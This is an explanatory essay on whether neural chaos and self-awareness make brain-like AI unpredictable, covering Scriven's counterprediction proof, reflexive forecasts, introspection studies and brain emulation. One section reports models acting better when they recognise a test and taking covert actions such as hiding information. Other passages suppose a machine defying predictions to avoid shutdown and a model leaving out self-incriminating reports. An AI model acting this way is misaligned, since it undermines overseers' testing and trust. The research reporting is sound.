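Experiments on animals support the idea that a single spike can have large effects inside the cortex. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from neurons in living rats' barrel cortex, the part of the somatosensory cortex that responds to the whiskers. They found that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to and detectably raises the local network's firing rate. From this they calculated that every neuron's voltage must fluctuate by about 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to the outside world. They concluded that the cortex probably carries information mainly in how often neurons fire, not in exactly when they fire.

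Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, found much less noise in mice that were using their whiskers to touch things. More than 70% of the spikes they recorded came in windows lasting milliseconds after a touch. The number of spikes per touch often varied as little as it could, since a neuron that averages half a spike per touch has to fire on some touches and not on others. Both results can be right, because London and colleagues measured the effects of a stray spike, while Hires and colleagues measured the response to a strong signal from outside. The simulated circuit shows both sensitivity and precision.

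### How chaotic the cortex is

A neuron's firing may look random even when it is deterministic. In the model described in *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory*, the output neurons follow fixed rules, yet their spikes resemble those of independent random processes and don't repeat from trial to trial. An observer therefore can't determine from irregular firing alone whether a circuit is noisy or chaotic, or how chaotic it is.

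Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024), in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, make this problem more acute. They varied how abruptly the neurons in their models start a spike. A neuron is most sensitive to a small input while its voltage is climbing towards a spike, and if the climb is very quick, a spike from another neuron rarely arrives during it. Above a certain abruptness, the networks spent long periods in a nearly stable state, with short bursts of intense chaos that involved only a few neurons at a time. The same trend appeared in a model of a full cortical column with 77,169 neurons and measured wiring probabilities. Engelken and colleagues think real cortical neurons start spikes abruptly enough for this kind of sparse chaos. The firing rates and their irregularity stayed almost the same throughout, so measuring only those would not have revealed the change in the chaos.

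Outside input can also reduce chaos, as Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020) found in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* when they fed fluctuating signals into simpler networks. In *Structured chaos shapes spike-response noise entropy in balanced neural networks*, Lajoie, Thivierge and Shea-Brown (2014) gave a chaotic network the same input repeatedly and found that the joint pattern of spikes across the network was at least ten times less variable than one would guess from single neurons. Lajoie, Lin and colleagues (2016) then showed in *Encoding in Balanced Networks* that the spikes of a strongly chaotic network keep enough information about its input for a program to identify easily which of two very similar inputs the network had received.

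Feedback may also keep chaos in check. Borjkhani, Sharif and Borjkhani (2026), in *Intrinsic chaos control in cortical circuits*, started from three equations that ecologists might use for competing species and reinterpreted the variables as excitatory neurons, inhibitory neurons and a slower modulating influence. About 87% of the settings they tested produced chaos. When they let the excitatory activity drive the inhibitory activity and added a pull that keeps the modulating influence near a baseline, the chaos gave way to regular cycles. They say they did not derive the equations from the biology of synapses, and they cite work by Nicola and colleagues in which a similar slow regulation created chaos in a different model. Feedback can evidently suppress chaos or create it, and a three-equation model can't show which effect prevails in a brain.

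The evidence for chaos at the scale of the whole brain is disputed. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, each of which picks up the combined signal of millions of neurons. AI Impacts considers it clear that EEGs of epileptic seizures show chaos. Some researchers have also reported signs of chaos in normal brain activity, but others have shown that certain kinds of noise produce the same signs. If the normal EEG is chaotic, its chaos involves so many variables that it is very hard to distinguish from noise. The distinction may not matter much for practical forecasting, because either chaos or noise would seriously hinder detailed prediction of the signal.

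Nervous tissue can also move in and out of chaos. AI Impacts describes experiments from the 1980s on the rabbit olfactory bulb, which processes smells. Its activity was chaotic until the rabbit smelled something it had learned to recognise, then settled into a regular rhythm that was different for each smell. In another experiment, the retinas of salamanders and people were shown a flashing light. At low frequencies, their response repeated with every flash. Above 9 flashes per second it repeated only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 it became chaotic. Whether brain activity is chaotic therefore depends on the part of the brain and what is happening to it at the time.

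### From spikes to conduct

Even if much of the cortex is chaotic much of the time, what a person, or a machine built like one, does can still be predictable more than a moment ahead when it doesn't depend on the details that chaos makes unpredictable. AI Impacts concludes that complete prediction or control of a human brain is impossible, even for a superintelligence. But it also calls the idea that human behaviour is wholly unpredictable "clearly false", since people can foresee some of it long in advance.

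Averaging is one reason why it might not. If a movement depends on the combined activity of many neurons, their individual errors partly cancel. Let N be the number of neurons, σ² the variance of each neuron's spike count, and ρ the average correlation between the errors of two neurons. The variance of the average is then

(σ²/N) · (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If 10,000 neurons each fire an average of five spikes in a short period, with a variance of 5, a single neuron's count is typically off from that average by about 45%. If the neurons' errors are independent, the average over all of them is off by only about 0.45%. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.01, it is off by about 4.5%, and adding more neurons hardly reduces that error.

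Averaging therefore works less well when neurons make the same errors at the same time. In the models of Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf, the average correlation between neurons shrank in inverse proportion to the size of the network, as averaging requires. Nolte and colleagues found that spike counts were much steadier than the large divergence in spike times would suggest, although the firing rate of the whole population also fluctuated differently in the two runs. *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* describes a model network in which the neurons' joint representation of a stimulus stayed stable while their individual spikes varied greatly.

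AI Impacts looks at the same issue at different scales. A computer's circuits hold each bit at 0 or 1, so the random motion of their atoms does not affect the result. The review argues that the brain has no level that is always free of chaos. This may be true, but it is a demanding standard, because a person's behaviour can be steady for an afternoon even if no level of the brain is steady under all conditions.

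Feedback from the world can correct errors that remain after averaging. If someone reaches for a cup and her hand drifts to the left, she sees it and moves her hand back to the right. Two runs of the same brain might send different spikes to the arm and move the hand along slightly different paths, but in both cases she would pick up the cup.

Brain activity may also have attractors, which are states or patterns that a system returns to after a small push, as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl. The rhythm that a familiar smell produces in a rabbit's olfactory bulb is a plausible example. Chaotic systems also have attractors. Their states drift apart but stay within a limited region, so a forecaster who knows that region can rule out states outside it.

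These mechanisms give much less protection when a decision is nearly tied. Suppose that a person chooses between two options by comparing their appeal, that one is better by an amount d, and that chaos and noise in the brain add a random error of typical size σ to the comparison. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of choosing the better option is

P = Φ(d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When d is three times σ, the person picks the better option 99.9% of the time, and a forecaster hardly needs to think about the brain at all. When d is a tenth of σ, the figure is 54%. The forecaster can then give the right odds, as with a bent coin, but can't do much better.

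Important decisions can be near-ties too. Someone who can't decide between two equally good jobs in different cities may choose based on a passing mood, and that choice will affect who their colleagues and friends are for years. Chaos could therefore make the course of a life hard to predict even if most days in it are routine. To find out how often people face such ties, we would have to study their behaviour, because recordings of neural spikes can't tell us.

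There is some direct evidence that very small causes in the brain can affect behaviour. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* cites experiments in which stimulating one neuron in a rodent's motor cortex moved a whisker. Stimulating one cell in the barrel cortex had a weak but statistically significant effect on the animal's behaviour, whereas stimulating one in the thalamus did not. Bernardi and Lindner, in *Optimal detection of single-cell stimulation in large random networks* (2017), call the barrel cortex result highly surprising if the cortex is so noisy and chaotic that only averages carry information. In their simulations, a simple detector matched the animals' performance if it gave slightly more weight to certain neurons. They treat this weighting as a stand-in for the animals' training.

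So the brain does not average everything away. But according to *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations*, the experimenters made the barrel cortex cell fire a rapid series of spikes, not just one extra spike, and the effect on behaviour was still weak. This is far from showing that ordinary synaptic failures regularly change what an animal does.

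### Chaos without self-awareness

Chaos gives the unpredictability claim a better basis than emergence alone does, because it explains why a forecast would fail and how soon. It gives no special role to self-awareness, however. One of the simplest chaotic networks consists of N units with random connections. The input h to each unit changes according to

τ · dhᵢ/dt = −hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ · tanh(hⱼ)

Here τ sets the speed, and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i. These strengths are random, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of g/√N. In 1988 Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers showed that in very large networks like this, activity dies out if g is below 1 and becomes chaotic if g is above 1. Strong enough connections make the network chaotic even though it has learned nothing and has no information about itself.

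In 2020, Engelken and colleagues calculated all the Lyapunov exponents of these networks, one for each unit, and found that the rate at which chaos amplifies uncertainty grows in proportion to the number of units. A larger network is therefore harder to forecast in detail. AI Impacts also reports chaos in single neurons of a spiny lobster and in traffic flow.

Designers may also choose to start a network near chaos, because some machine-learning research suggests that recurrent networks learn more easily when their initial connection strengths are near g = 1, the edge of chaos. Engineers who built a brain-like AI could estimate its Lyapunov exponents in the same way, without first deciding whether it was self-aware. They could also copy the program exactly, so δ would be zero and chaos would amplify mainly unforeseen inputs.

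## What self-awareness is, and whether it makes a system harder to predict

Chaos doesn't depend on self-awareness, but self-awareness might make a machine hard to predict in another way, by letting it discover what people expect of it and do something else. Whether it could do that depends on what it knows about itself. People use "self-awareness" for at least four different things, and a system can have some without the others.

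### Four things people call self-awareness

Self-recognition means telling oneself apart from everything else. In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup reported that he had dabbed red dye on the faces of anaesthetised chimpanzees. When they woke up and looked in a mirror, they touched the marks, which they couldn't see without it. Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported in 2019 that cleaner wrasses, which are small reef fish, scraped their throats after seeing a mark there in a mirror. Biologists disagree about whether the fish understand that the reflection is their own, which makes the test hard to interpret. A similar test for a language model is to pick out its own writing. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 did this better than chance, and that models which recognised their own summaries better also tended to rate them more highly. Self-recognition could therefore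 bias a model that grades other models' work.

Self-monitoring means keeping track of one's own states, such as what one remembers and how sure one is. Robert Hampton tested this in rhesus monkeys in 2001. Each monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, could either take a memory test for a peanut or decline it for a less tasty pellet. The monkeys scored better on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they could not decline, which suggests they could tell when they had forgotten. A phone that dims its screen when its battery runs low also uses information about itself, so self-monitoring can be very simple. People can still be bad at it. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, and the shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right, but none gave its position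 as a reason.

A system knows its situation if it knows what it is, where it is and what is going on. Researchers test language models for this by asking them questions about themselves, such as whether a piece of text comes from a real user or from a test. Rudolf Laine and colleagues published a set of more than 13,000 such questions in 2024. A model that correctly gives its own name may do so only because its developers trained it to repeat the sentence. A model gives better evidence that it knows its situation when it uses a fact about itself to solve a new problem, for example by working out that it can't know yesterday's news because its training ended months ago.

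Phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, has no agreed test. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their field of view, yet they can point to a light there far more accurately than they could by guessing. This condition, called blindsight, suggests that a system can respond to something without experiencing it in the usual way. A chatbot's statements about its feelings are also poor evidence of experience, because it learned to write from text in which people often describe their own.

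Self-recognition, self-monitoring and knowledge of one's situation can all change a system's behaviour by giving it information to act on. Philosophers disagree about whether experience has any further effect, but as with the robot's arm, a forecaster may not need to know whether the system feels anything. So the argument that self-awareness makes a system unpredictable has to rest on what the system knows, particularly whether it can find out that someone has made a prediction about it.

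### Doing the opposite of a prediction

In 1960 the brain scientist Donald MacKay argued that a person is never bound to accept a prediction of her own choice. Suppose a scientist works out from the state of Anna's brain that she will choose tea. If Anna comes to believe this, her brain changes, so the scientist's calculation no longer describes it. She may still choose tea, but she would not be wrong to treat the choice as open.

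The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, turned a similar idea into a proof that some behaviour is unpredictable. He pointed out that people can respond to an unannounced prediction. For example, an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record for collisions. The driver realises that the agent expects another serious accident, drives more carefully, and may prove the agent wrong.

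The proof concerns a chooser who cares more about surprising the predictor than about getting the best option. If u is the value of the surprise and the options themselves have values v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, this means that

u > max(v) − min(v)

A diner who would enjoy the fish six points more than the salad, but would enjoy proving the waiter wrong by ten points, meets this condition. Scriven also assumes that the chooser knows all the information the predictor has and has enough time and computing power to work out its consequences. The proof then runs as follows:

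1. Suppose that the predictor's information implies that the chooser will take a certain option.
2. The chooser has the same information, so he can work out this prediction too.
3. He would rather surprise the predictor, so he takes something else.
4. The information therefore implied either a false prediction or none at all.

A chooser who doesn't know the predictor's information can pick at random. If he has n options and rolls a fair n-sided die, the predictor will guess right one time in n. If he works out the prediction, he can avoid it every time. This gains him an average of u/n over rolling the die, where u is the value of a surprise to him. With two options, that is half the value of a surprise, but with a hundred it is only a hundredth, which is hardly worth the effort.

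Scriven had people in mind, but a very simple machine can do the same thing. The philosopher of physics Jenann Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and the other way round. An electrician could build one by crossing two wires. More information or a faster computer won't help the predictor, because the prediction is one of the causes of what the box does. If we write 0 for red and 1 for green, the box turns a prediction p into 1 − p, and a correct prediction would have to satisfy

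p = 1 − p

The box contains no self-awareness, free will or randomness, and an onlooker who sees which prediction goes in can tell which light will flash. Only a predictor who must enter his own prediction into the box is bound to be wrong, whether he enters 0 or 1.

This is compatible with determinism, the idea that the laws of nature and the state of the universe at one time fix everything that happens later, because determinism doesn't require that anyone inside the universe be able to predict everything. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew those laws and that state and could calculate the entire future. If it had to tell the box its prediction, it would apparently be both right and wrong. Ismael replies that no such intelligence could exist inside the universe. It would have to know that nothing beyond the facts it had collected could influence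 the result, and no collection of facts can establish that. According to relativity, no signal can travel faster than light, which takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth from the Sun. A solar flare that erupts now could therefore disturb a radio here in eight minutes, and nobody on Earth can yet know about it.

Self-awareness does make some difference, though. The box reacts only to a prediction that arrives at its input in the right form. A machine that understood its situation might overhear a prediction, infer one from the way people treated it, or recognise one in any language, so it could defy many more predictions than the box, if it wanted to.

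The machine would also need a reason to defy predictions. Scriven accepts that his proof doesn't apply to people who have no wish to defy the predictor, such as someone with a compulsion or a rational, benevolent person. If a friend tells you that you will order coffee, as you do every morning, you will probably order coffee. The unpredictability claim holds only for a machine that puts surprise above its other goals, and self-awareness doesn't imply that preference. A machine that wanted to avoid being switched off might have a reason to defy certain predictions, but its makers could partly foresee which ones.

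Scriven notes that someone determined to defy prediction, with n options to choose from, can prove at most n − 1 different predictions wrong. If a diner must order one of three dishes and three waiters each predict a different one, one waiter will be right. A vague prediction is also more likely to be right than a detailed one. We can be sure that the diner will order something, and fairly sure that he won't order a dish we pick at random from a menu of fifty, though neither prediction is very useful.

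### Predictions in a sealed envelope

The simplest way to predict someone who defies every prediction they hear is to keep the prediction secret. A forecaster can seal it in an envelope and open it after the event. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) discusses this method and a digital version called a cryptographic commitment. The forecaster combines the prediction with a long random number and puts both through a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. She publishes the result before the event and reveals the prediction and the number afterwards. Anyone can then repeat the calculation to check that she did not change the prediction. The box with the two lights cannot defeat this method, because no prediction reaches its input.

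Scriven's chooser can work out the prediction for himself, but only if he knows what the forecaster knows and can calculate as well as she can. Scriven agrees that she may succeed if the chooser wrongly thinks he has all her information. She may also succeed if she has more computing power. According to Aaronson, another agent needs only slightly more computing power than you have to predict you. He relies on the time hierarchy theorem, a result in computer science which shows that computers can solve some problems only if they are given somewhat more time.

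Engineers can predict what an AI program will do by secretly running a copy of it, which an insurance agent can't do with a customer. They can also keep the program from learning anything between the test and the real event. If it uses a random number generator to avoid being predictable, they can copy the generator's starting number. This method would fail if the AI drew its random numbers from a physical source, such as radioactive decay. It would also fail for a slot machine built that way, so this kind of unpredictability doesn't depend on self-awareness.

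Keeping forecasts secret is a problem, however, because regulators and customers need to know what developers expect a system to do. If the forecasts are made public, a system that reads the news may learn of them. Scriven also describes how a successful method of prediction can stop working. Suppose someone discovers a gadget that correctly predicts a rebel's choices during a trial, although nobody knows how it works. The trial gives the forecaster good reason to trust the gadget. But if the rebel learns about the trial and can consult the gadget too, it must start to fail, because he can now do the opposite of whatever it predicts.

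### When a published forecast can be right

Economists faced the same problem in the 1950s, because a published forecast can alter what voters or traders do. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *Reflexive Prediction*, describe the regress that made people think correct public forecasts were impossible. A forecaster allows for the public's reaction and changes her forecast, but the public then reacts to the changed forecast, and so on without end. In 1954 they and Herbert Simon, working separately, showed that there is often a way out. Simon studied election polls, while Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains their common method. Let R(p) be what will happen if the forecaster announces p. She needs a forecast that stays true after she has announced it:

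p = R(p)

Such a value is called a fixed point. One exists whenever the forecast and the result are confined to the same range, such as 0 to 1, and R is continuous, which means that a tiny change in the forecast causes only a tiny change in the result. If we draw R as an unbroken line from the left side of a square to the right, the line has to meet the diagonal, where the result equals the forecast.

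Suppose that an AI has an 80% chance of taking some action if nobody announces a forecast, and that announcing a probability p lowers this chance to

R(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p

If the forecaster announces 0.8, the chance falls to 0.4, so she is wrong. If she announces 0.4, the chance becomes 0.6, and she is wrong again. Repeating the correction gives 0.5, then 0.55, then 0.525, and so on, approaching a forecast that is still correct after she announces it. She can find that forecast in one step by solving p = 0.8 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53.

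The published forecast is correct but less useful than the secret one. Its average squared error, calculated as for the bent coin, is about 0.25, almost as high as for a fair coin toss. The secret forecast of 0.8 has an average squared error of 0.16. Announcing the forecast has therefore made this AI harder to predict.

Scriven argued that a person can defeat probabilistic predictions too. If the predictor says that a person will choose from the first half of a list r% of the time, he wrote, the person can choose from it (100 − r)% of the time. But this fails when r is 50, because the person then does what the predictor said. To defeat every published probability, a person would need a rule with a jump in it, such as always acting when the forecast is below 50% and never acting when it is 50% or more. No forecast p satisfies p = R(p) for that rule. A machine could easily follow it, but a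 person who reacted in opposite ways to forecasts of 49.9% and 50% would be rather unusual.

A correct forecast can also exist without anyone being able to find it. To solve the equation, the forecaster has to know R, which includes how far people will believe her. Palacio-Vera calls these requirements stringent and says forecasters may never discover the right value. He reports that in a later model of farm prices by Kurt Rothschild, a public forecast that was slightly wrong could keep the price from ever settling. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argues that at least one correct forecast exists in most cases where a public forecast would defeat itself. Jordan (1980), however, found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow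 class of data.

Whether a public forecast is correct also depends on how people react to one another. Palacio-Vera's own model contains "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. A customer who empties his bank account because he expects others to do so is a tracker, and a driver who avoids a road because she expects a traffic jam is a hermit. In a group with many hermits who learn from their mistakes, a public forecast can be correct whenever a private one can, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe her. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes a public forecast, it can come true even when no correct private forecast was possible.

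A self-aware AI might also behave as people predict it will. A language model that has read how people expect a helpful assistant to behave, or a rebellious machine in a science-fiction story, may behave that way itself. If so, publishing a prediction about the system would make it easier to predict, but publishing a prediction that it will deceive people could make it more likely to do so.

### What a system cannot know about itself

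A system that tries to predict itself has an extra difficulty, because it can't put its answer in an envelope that it is unable to open. Takács traces the claim that self-prediction is impossible to papers that the philosopher Karl Popper published in 1950. A more recent version is by Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*. Suppose that a program A could take any program S and any input i and correctly calculate whether S would output 0 or 1. Somebody could then write a program R that takes the code of a program p, uses A to find out what p would do when given its own code, and outputs the opposite:

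R(p) = 1 − A(p; p)

When R runs on its own code, it outputs 1 − A(R; R). But if A works, A(R; R) equals that same output. Neither 0 nor 1 equals 1 minus itself, so A cannot give a correct answer here. The contradiction disappears only if A runs forever without answering, which means it doesn't work for every program.

The proof doesn't support Nayakar and Srikanth's much broader conclusion that free will must come from something beyond physics and that no algorithm can imitate it. R is itself an ordinary program of a few lines, and it defeats A by the same trick as the box with two lights. Like Rice's theorem, the proof rules out only a method that works for every program, and a different method could still predict R.

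Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines this kind of limit with chaos. He sketches a proof that no AI making forecasts in a chaotic environment can calculate its own prediction horizon, or how far ahead its forecasts can be trusted, for every possible environment. An AI could still estimate its horizon in a particular environment by checking old forecasts against what happened, as weather services do. Brcic and Yampolskiy also list limited self-awareness among their impossibility results and sketch a proof, but they rule out only perfect self-awareness.

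These limits restrict what a system can know about itself, but they don't similarly restrict what an outside observer can know about it. A person deciding what to have for dinner doesn't know what she will choose until she has decided, but her husband may have known hours earlier. In some cases, an observer with a faster computer and a good record of a self-aware system's past could predict the system more easily than it could predict itself.

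Self-reference can also make prediction easier. Ismael imagines asking a machine whether the answer it is about to display will be "no". It can't answer correctly, but if it is asked what answer it is about to display, whatever it displays will be right. Many human plans work a little like this. A woman who tells a friend that she will be at the station at six makes her arrival more likely by saying so. If an AI had enough control over its later behaviour to keep its word, asking it what it intended to do would be a good way to predict what it would do.

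### What language models can report about themselves

A model's answers about itself help a forecaster only if they contain something an outsider couldn't learn as easily from its behaviour. Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues tested this in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model to predict simple features of its own answers, such as whether it would choose a short-term or a long-term option, and trained a second model to make the same predictions from examples of the first one's behaviour. Meta's Llama 3 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was correct 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o is the more capable model, so it should have done about as well as Llama if all the useful information were visible from outside.

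The researchers also trained some models further to change their behaviour. The models' predictions about themselves shifted towards the new behaviour, as one would expect if the models were drawing on something internal. But they did not do well on more complicated tasks, such as predicting features of a longer piece of writing. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

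*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), a later study by Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald, tested 21 open models. A language model assigns a probability to every string of words, so researchers can measure which of two sentences it gives a higher probability and also ask it which one is grammatical. If a model could introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model, but the study found no sign of this. The two studies used different tasks, and Binder's models had special training, so both findings may be correct. Together they suggest that self-knowledge in language models is patchy.

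Comparing a model's answers with its behaviour doesn't show how it arrives at those answers. Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tried a more direct method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Because he had added the pattern, he knew the correct answer. In successful trials, the model reported an injected thought and named it before the concept had affected anything it had written, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own words.

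Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, succeeded in only about 20% of trials, even when Lindsey injected the pattern at the best place and strength. If the pattern was too weak, the model missed it, and if it was too strong, the answers became confused. With such a low success rate, the model's reports would be a poor way to monitor its internal states. But the model very rarely reported an injected thought when there was none, so a positive report was informative.

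In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the matching concept into its earlier activity, it more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it, much like the shoppers with their stockings. This suggests that the model was checking its earlier internal activity, and it shows how such a check can go wrong. Lindsey says his results do not establish that the model has phenomenal consciousness.

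For forecasting, it doesn't matter much whether such a report comes with an experience. A fuel gauge is useful because its needle moves with the level of petrol in the tank. If a model's reports vary with its internal states, adding them to the record of its behaviour will either improve the best available forecast or leave it unchanged. Unlike a fuel gauge, though, a self-aware AI might work out why its reports are being read, and that could change what it reports.

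### When a model recognises a test

Developers predict how a model will behave in use largely by testing it beforehand. This works if the model behaves in roughly the same way in both settings. A model with evaluation awareness, meaning it can recognise when it is being tested, may behave differently in tests than in use. This can happen even if the model isn't trying to defy anyone, for instance because it has learned that cautious answers score well on tests.

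Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked several models to tell them apart. A model's score was the chance that it rated a random test as more likely to be a test than a random real case, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

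Training can make AI models mention tests more often in their reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They looked for covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user, and read the reasoning that the models wrote before acting. In one experimental OpenAI training run, the share of cases in which this reasoning mentioned a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

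A model's remark about a test might not affect its behaviour, so the researchers also edited the written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being tested and rarer when they added them, so awareness of the test was responsible for some of the good behaviour. The project's main result was that special training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, but some of that fall may have come from the model getting better at detecting tests.

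Anthropic found something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the model's September 2025 system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests, the company wrote that the model had remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising a test, some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent. Looking only for open remarks would have missed part of the effect, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. According to the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the outside tester Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in early testing that it didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

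A made-up example shows how far a test can mislead. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it takes a situation to be real and in 0.5% when it takes it to be a test, and that it recognises 80% of tests. The testers will see misbehaviour in

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%

of cases. If the model never mistakes real use for a test, the true rate after release will be 5%, more than three times as high. The model's behaviour follows a simple rule, and a forecaster who knew how often it recognised tests, and how it behaved when it did, could work backwards from 1.4% to 5%. Without those two figures, she would have a precise measurement of the wrong thing.

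A model that can describe its internal states and understands why testers are asking about them could also leave out whatever might count against it. Developers can compare its reports with its internal activity, as Lindsey did, but only for states they know how to find. They can also make tests more realistic, although a model trained on accounts of earlier tests may learn to recognise the realistic ones too. Records of real use don't have this weakness unless the model suspects that someone is watching, but they become available only after people have started to rely on the model.

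## What brain emulation is, and how much must be known to do it

Developers who test an AI model at least know how they built it. The emulation claim is that nobody knows enough about the brain to build a machine that copies it. How much someone would need to know depends on what counts as a copy.

### Copying outputs and copying causes

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it produces the same outputs as the original when given the same inputs and starting state, however it arrives at them. They call it an emulation if it produces those outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail.

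Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could learn to write in the diarist's style and express her opinions. But if a friend asked it about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent an answer. An emulation of her brain would either recall the event or report that she had no memory of it. A diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it, so many different brains could have produced the same pages, and training on those pages cannot determine which one did.

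Sandberg and Bostrom put the distinction in symbols. Let x be the state of a system, I its input and O its output. The system changes according to

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), with O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own rules, F and G. It simulates the system if its outputs match the system's within some tolerance. It emulates the system if F is also the same as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

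No model of a chaotic system can meet even the first condition for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, in which the model's errors only have to be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy would then do something the original might equally well have done. By this standard, an emulation can be good even though chaos prevents it from repeating a person's future spike for spike. The two runs of the simulated rat cortex that drifted apart within milliseconds, for example, were both good runs of the same circuit.

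The website version of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) also sets out what a model needs to count as a "minimal brain emulation". The model must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate connectome at the level of single synapses, distinguish different types of cell, use at least point neurons, and run on the timescale of spikes. The website defines a "whole brain" as at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, whereas the report's full text sets the threshold at 90% of the neurons. Even under the stricter definition, a model of a human brain could leave out about four billion neurons.

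These criteria classify a model without measuring how good it is, so a model could meet all of them and still predict the brain's activity badly. The website's list also doesn't include neuromodulators or lasting changes in synapses, so a model might qualify without being able to learn anything.

### Levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap lists eleven levels at which someone might model a brain. They adapted the list from one John Fiala introduced at their 2007 workshop in Oxford.

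| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Modules that process information, as in classic AI programs |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | Groups of neurons, by their average activity |
| 4 | Spiking neurons, and synapses whose state changes |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and the activity of genes |
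| 8 | The states of protein complexes, in which several proteins join together |
| 9 | Where those complexes are inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules and their random behaviour |
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

From level 4 onwards, each level adds to the contents of the one before. A modeller at level 1 needs little computing power but has to know what each part of the brain computes, which is probably very complicated. Near the bottom of the table, the physics is better understood, but the modeller needs enormous amounts of data and computing power.

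In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought an emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two hoped a coarser model would do, and two thought parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first. The minimum that Zanichelli and colleagues set in 2025, a model made of point neurons, is at level 4, the coarse end of the range most participants expected.

Sandberg and Bostrom hope that the brain has scale separation, meaning that a model at some level of detail can ignore everything below that level. A program that emulates an old games console can track the console's bits without simulating its electric currents. In a turbulent fluid, however, small eddies affect large ones, so a model can't safely leave them out. A brain model may be able to stop at the synapse. If all that matters about a synapse's chemistry is how often a spike triggers a release of neurotransmitter,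 a modeller can replace the chemistry with a random number generator. Synapses also change with use, so the modeller would need a rule for that too.

No one knows whether the brain has such a level, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible without one. The experiments in which stimulating one neuron affected an animal's behaviour are a reason to distrust level 3, which averages over groups of neurons, but they are not evidence that single molecules matter in the same way.

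The level of detail needed also depends on what people want from the copy. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that behaves and learns like a typical member of its species from an emulation of one individual, such as a particular dog, which its owner should be able to recognise. A self-aware machine with a human-like architecture would need only to resemble people in general, which might require less detail. It is harder to settle how much detail conscious experience would require. In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that whether a wiring diagram is enough to reproduce a mind depends partly on which theory of consciousness is right. If the chemistry of neurons matters as well as their connections, he thinks the route to emulation is much less clear.

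### Three kinds of knowledge

The knowledge that the emulation claim demands could be any of at least three things:

- a theory of thinking, which explains how the brain's activity produces memories, decisions and awareness;
- component models, which describe how each type of part behaves, such as when a certain type of neuron fires;
- brain data, which record what parts one particular brain has and how they are connected.

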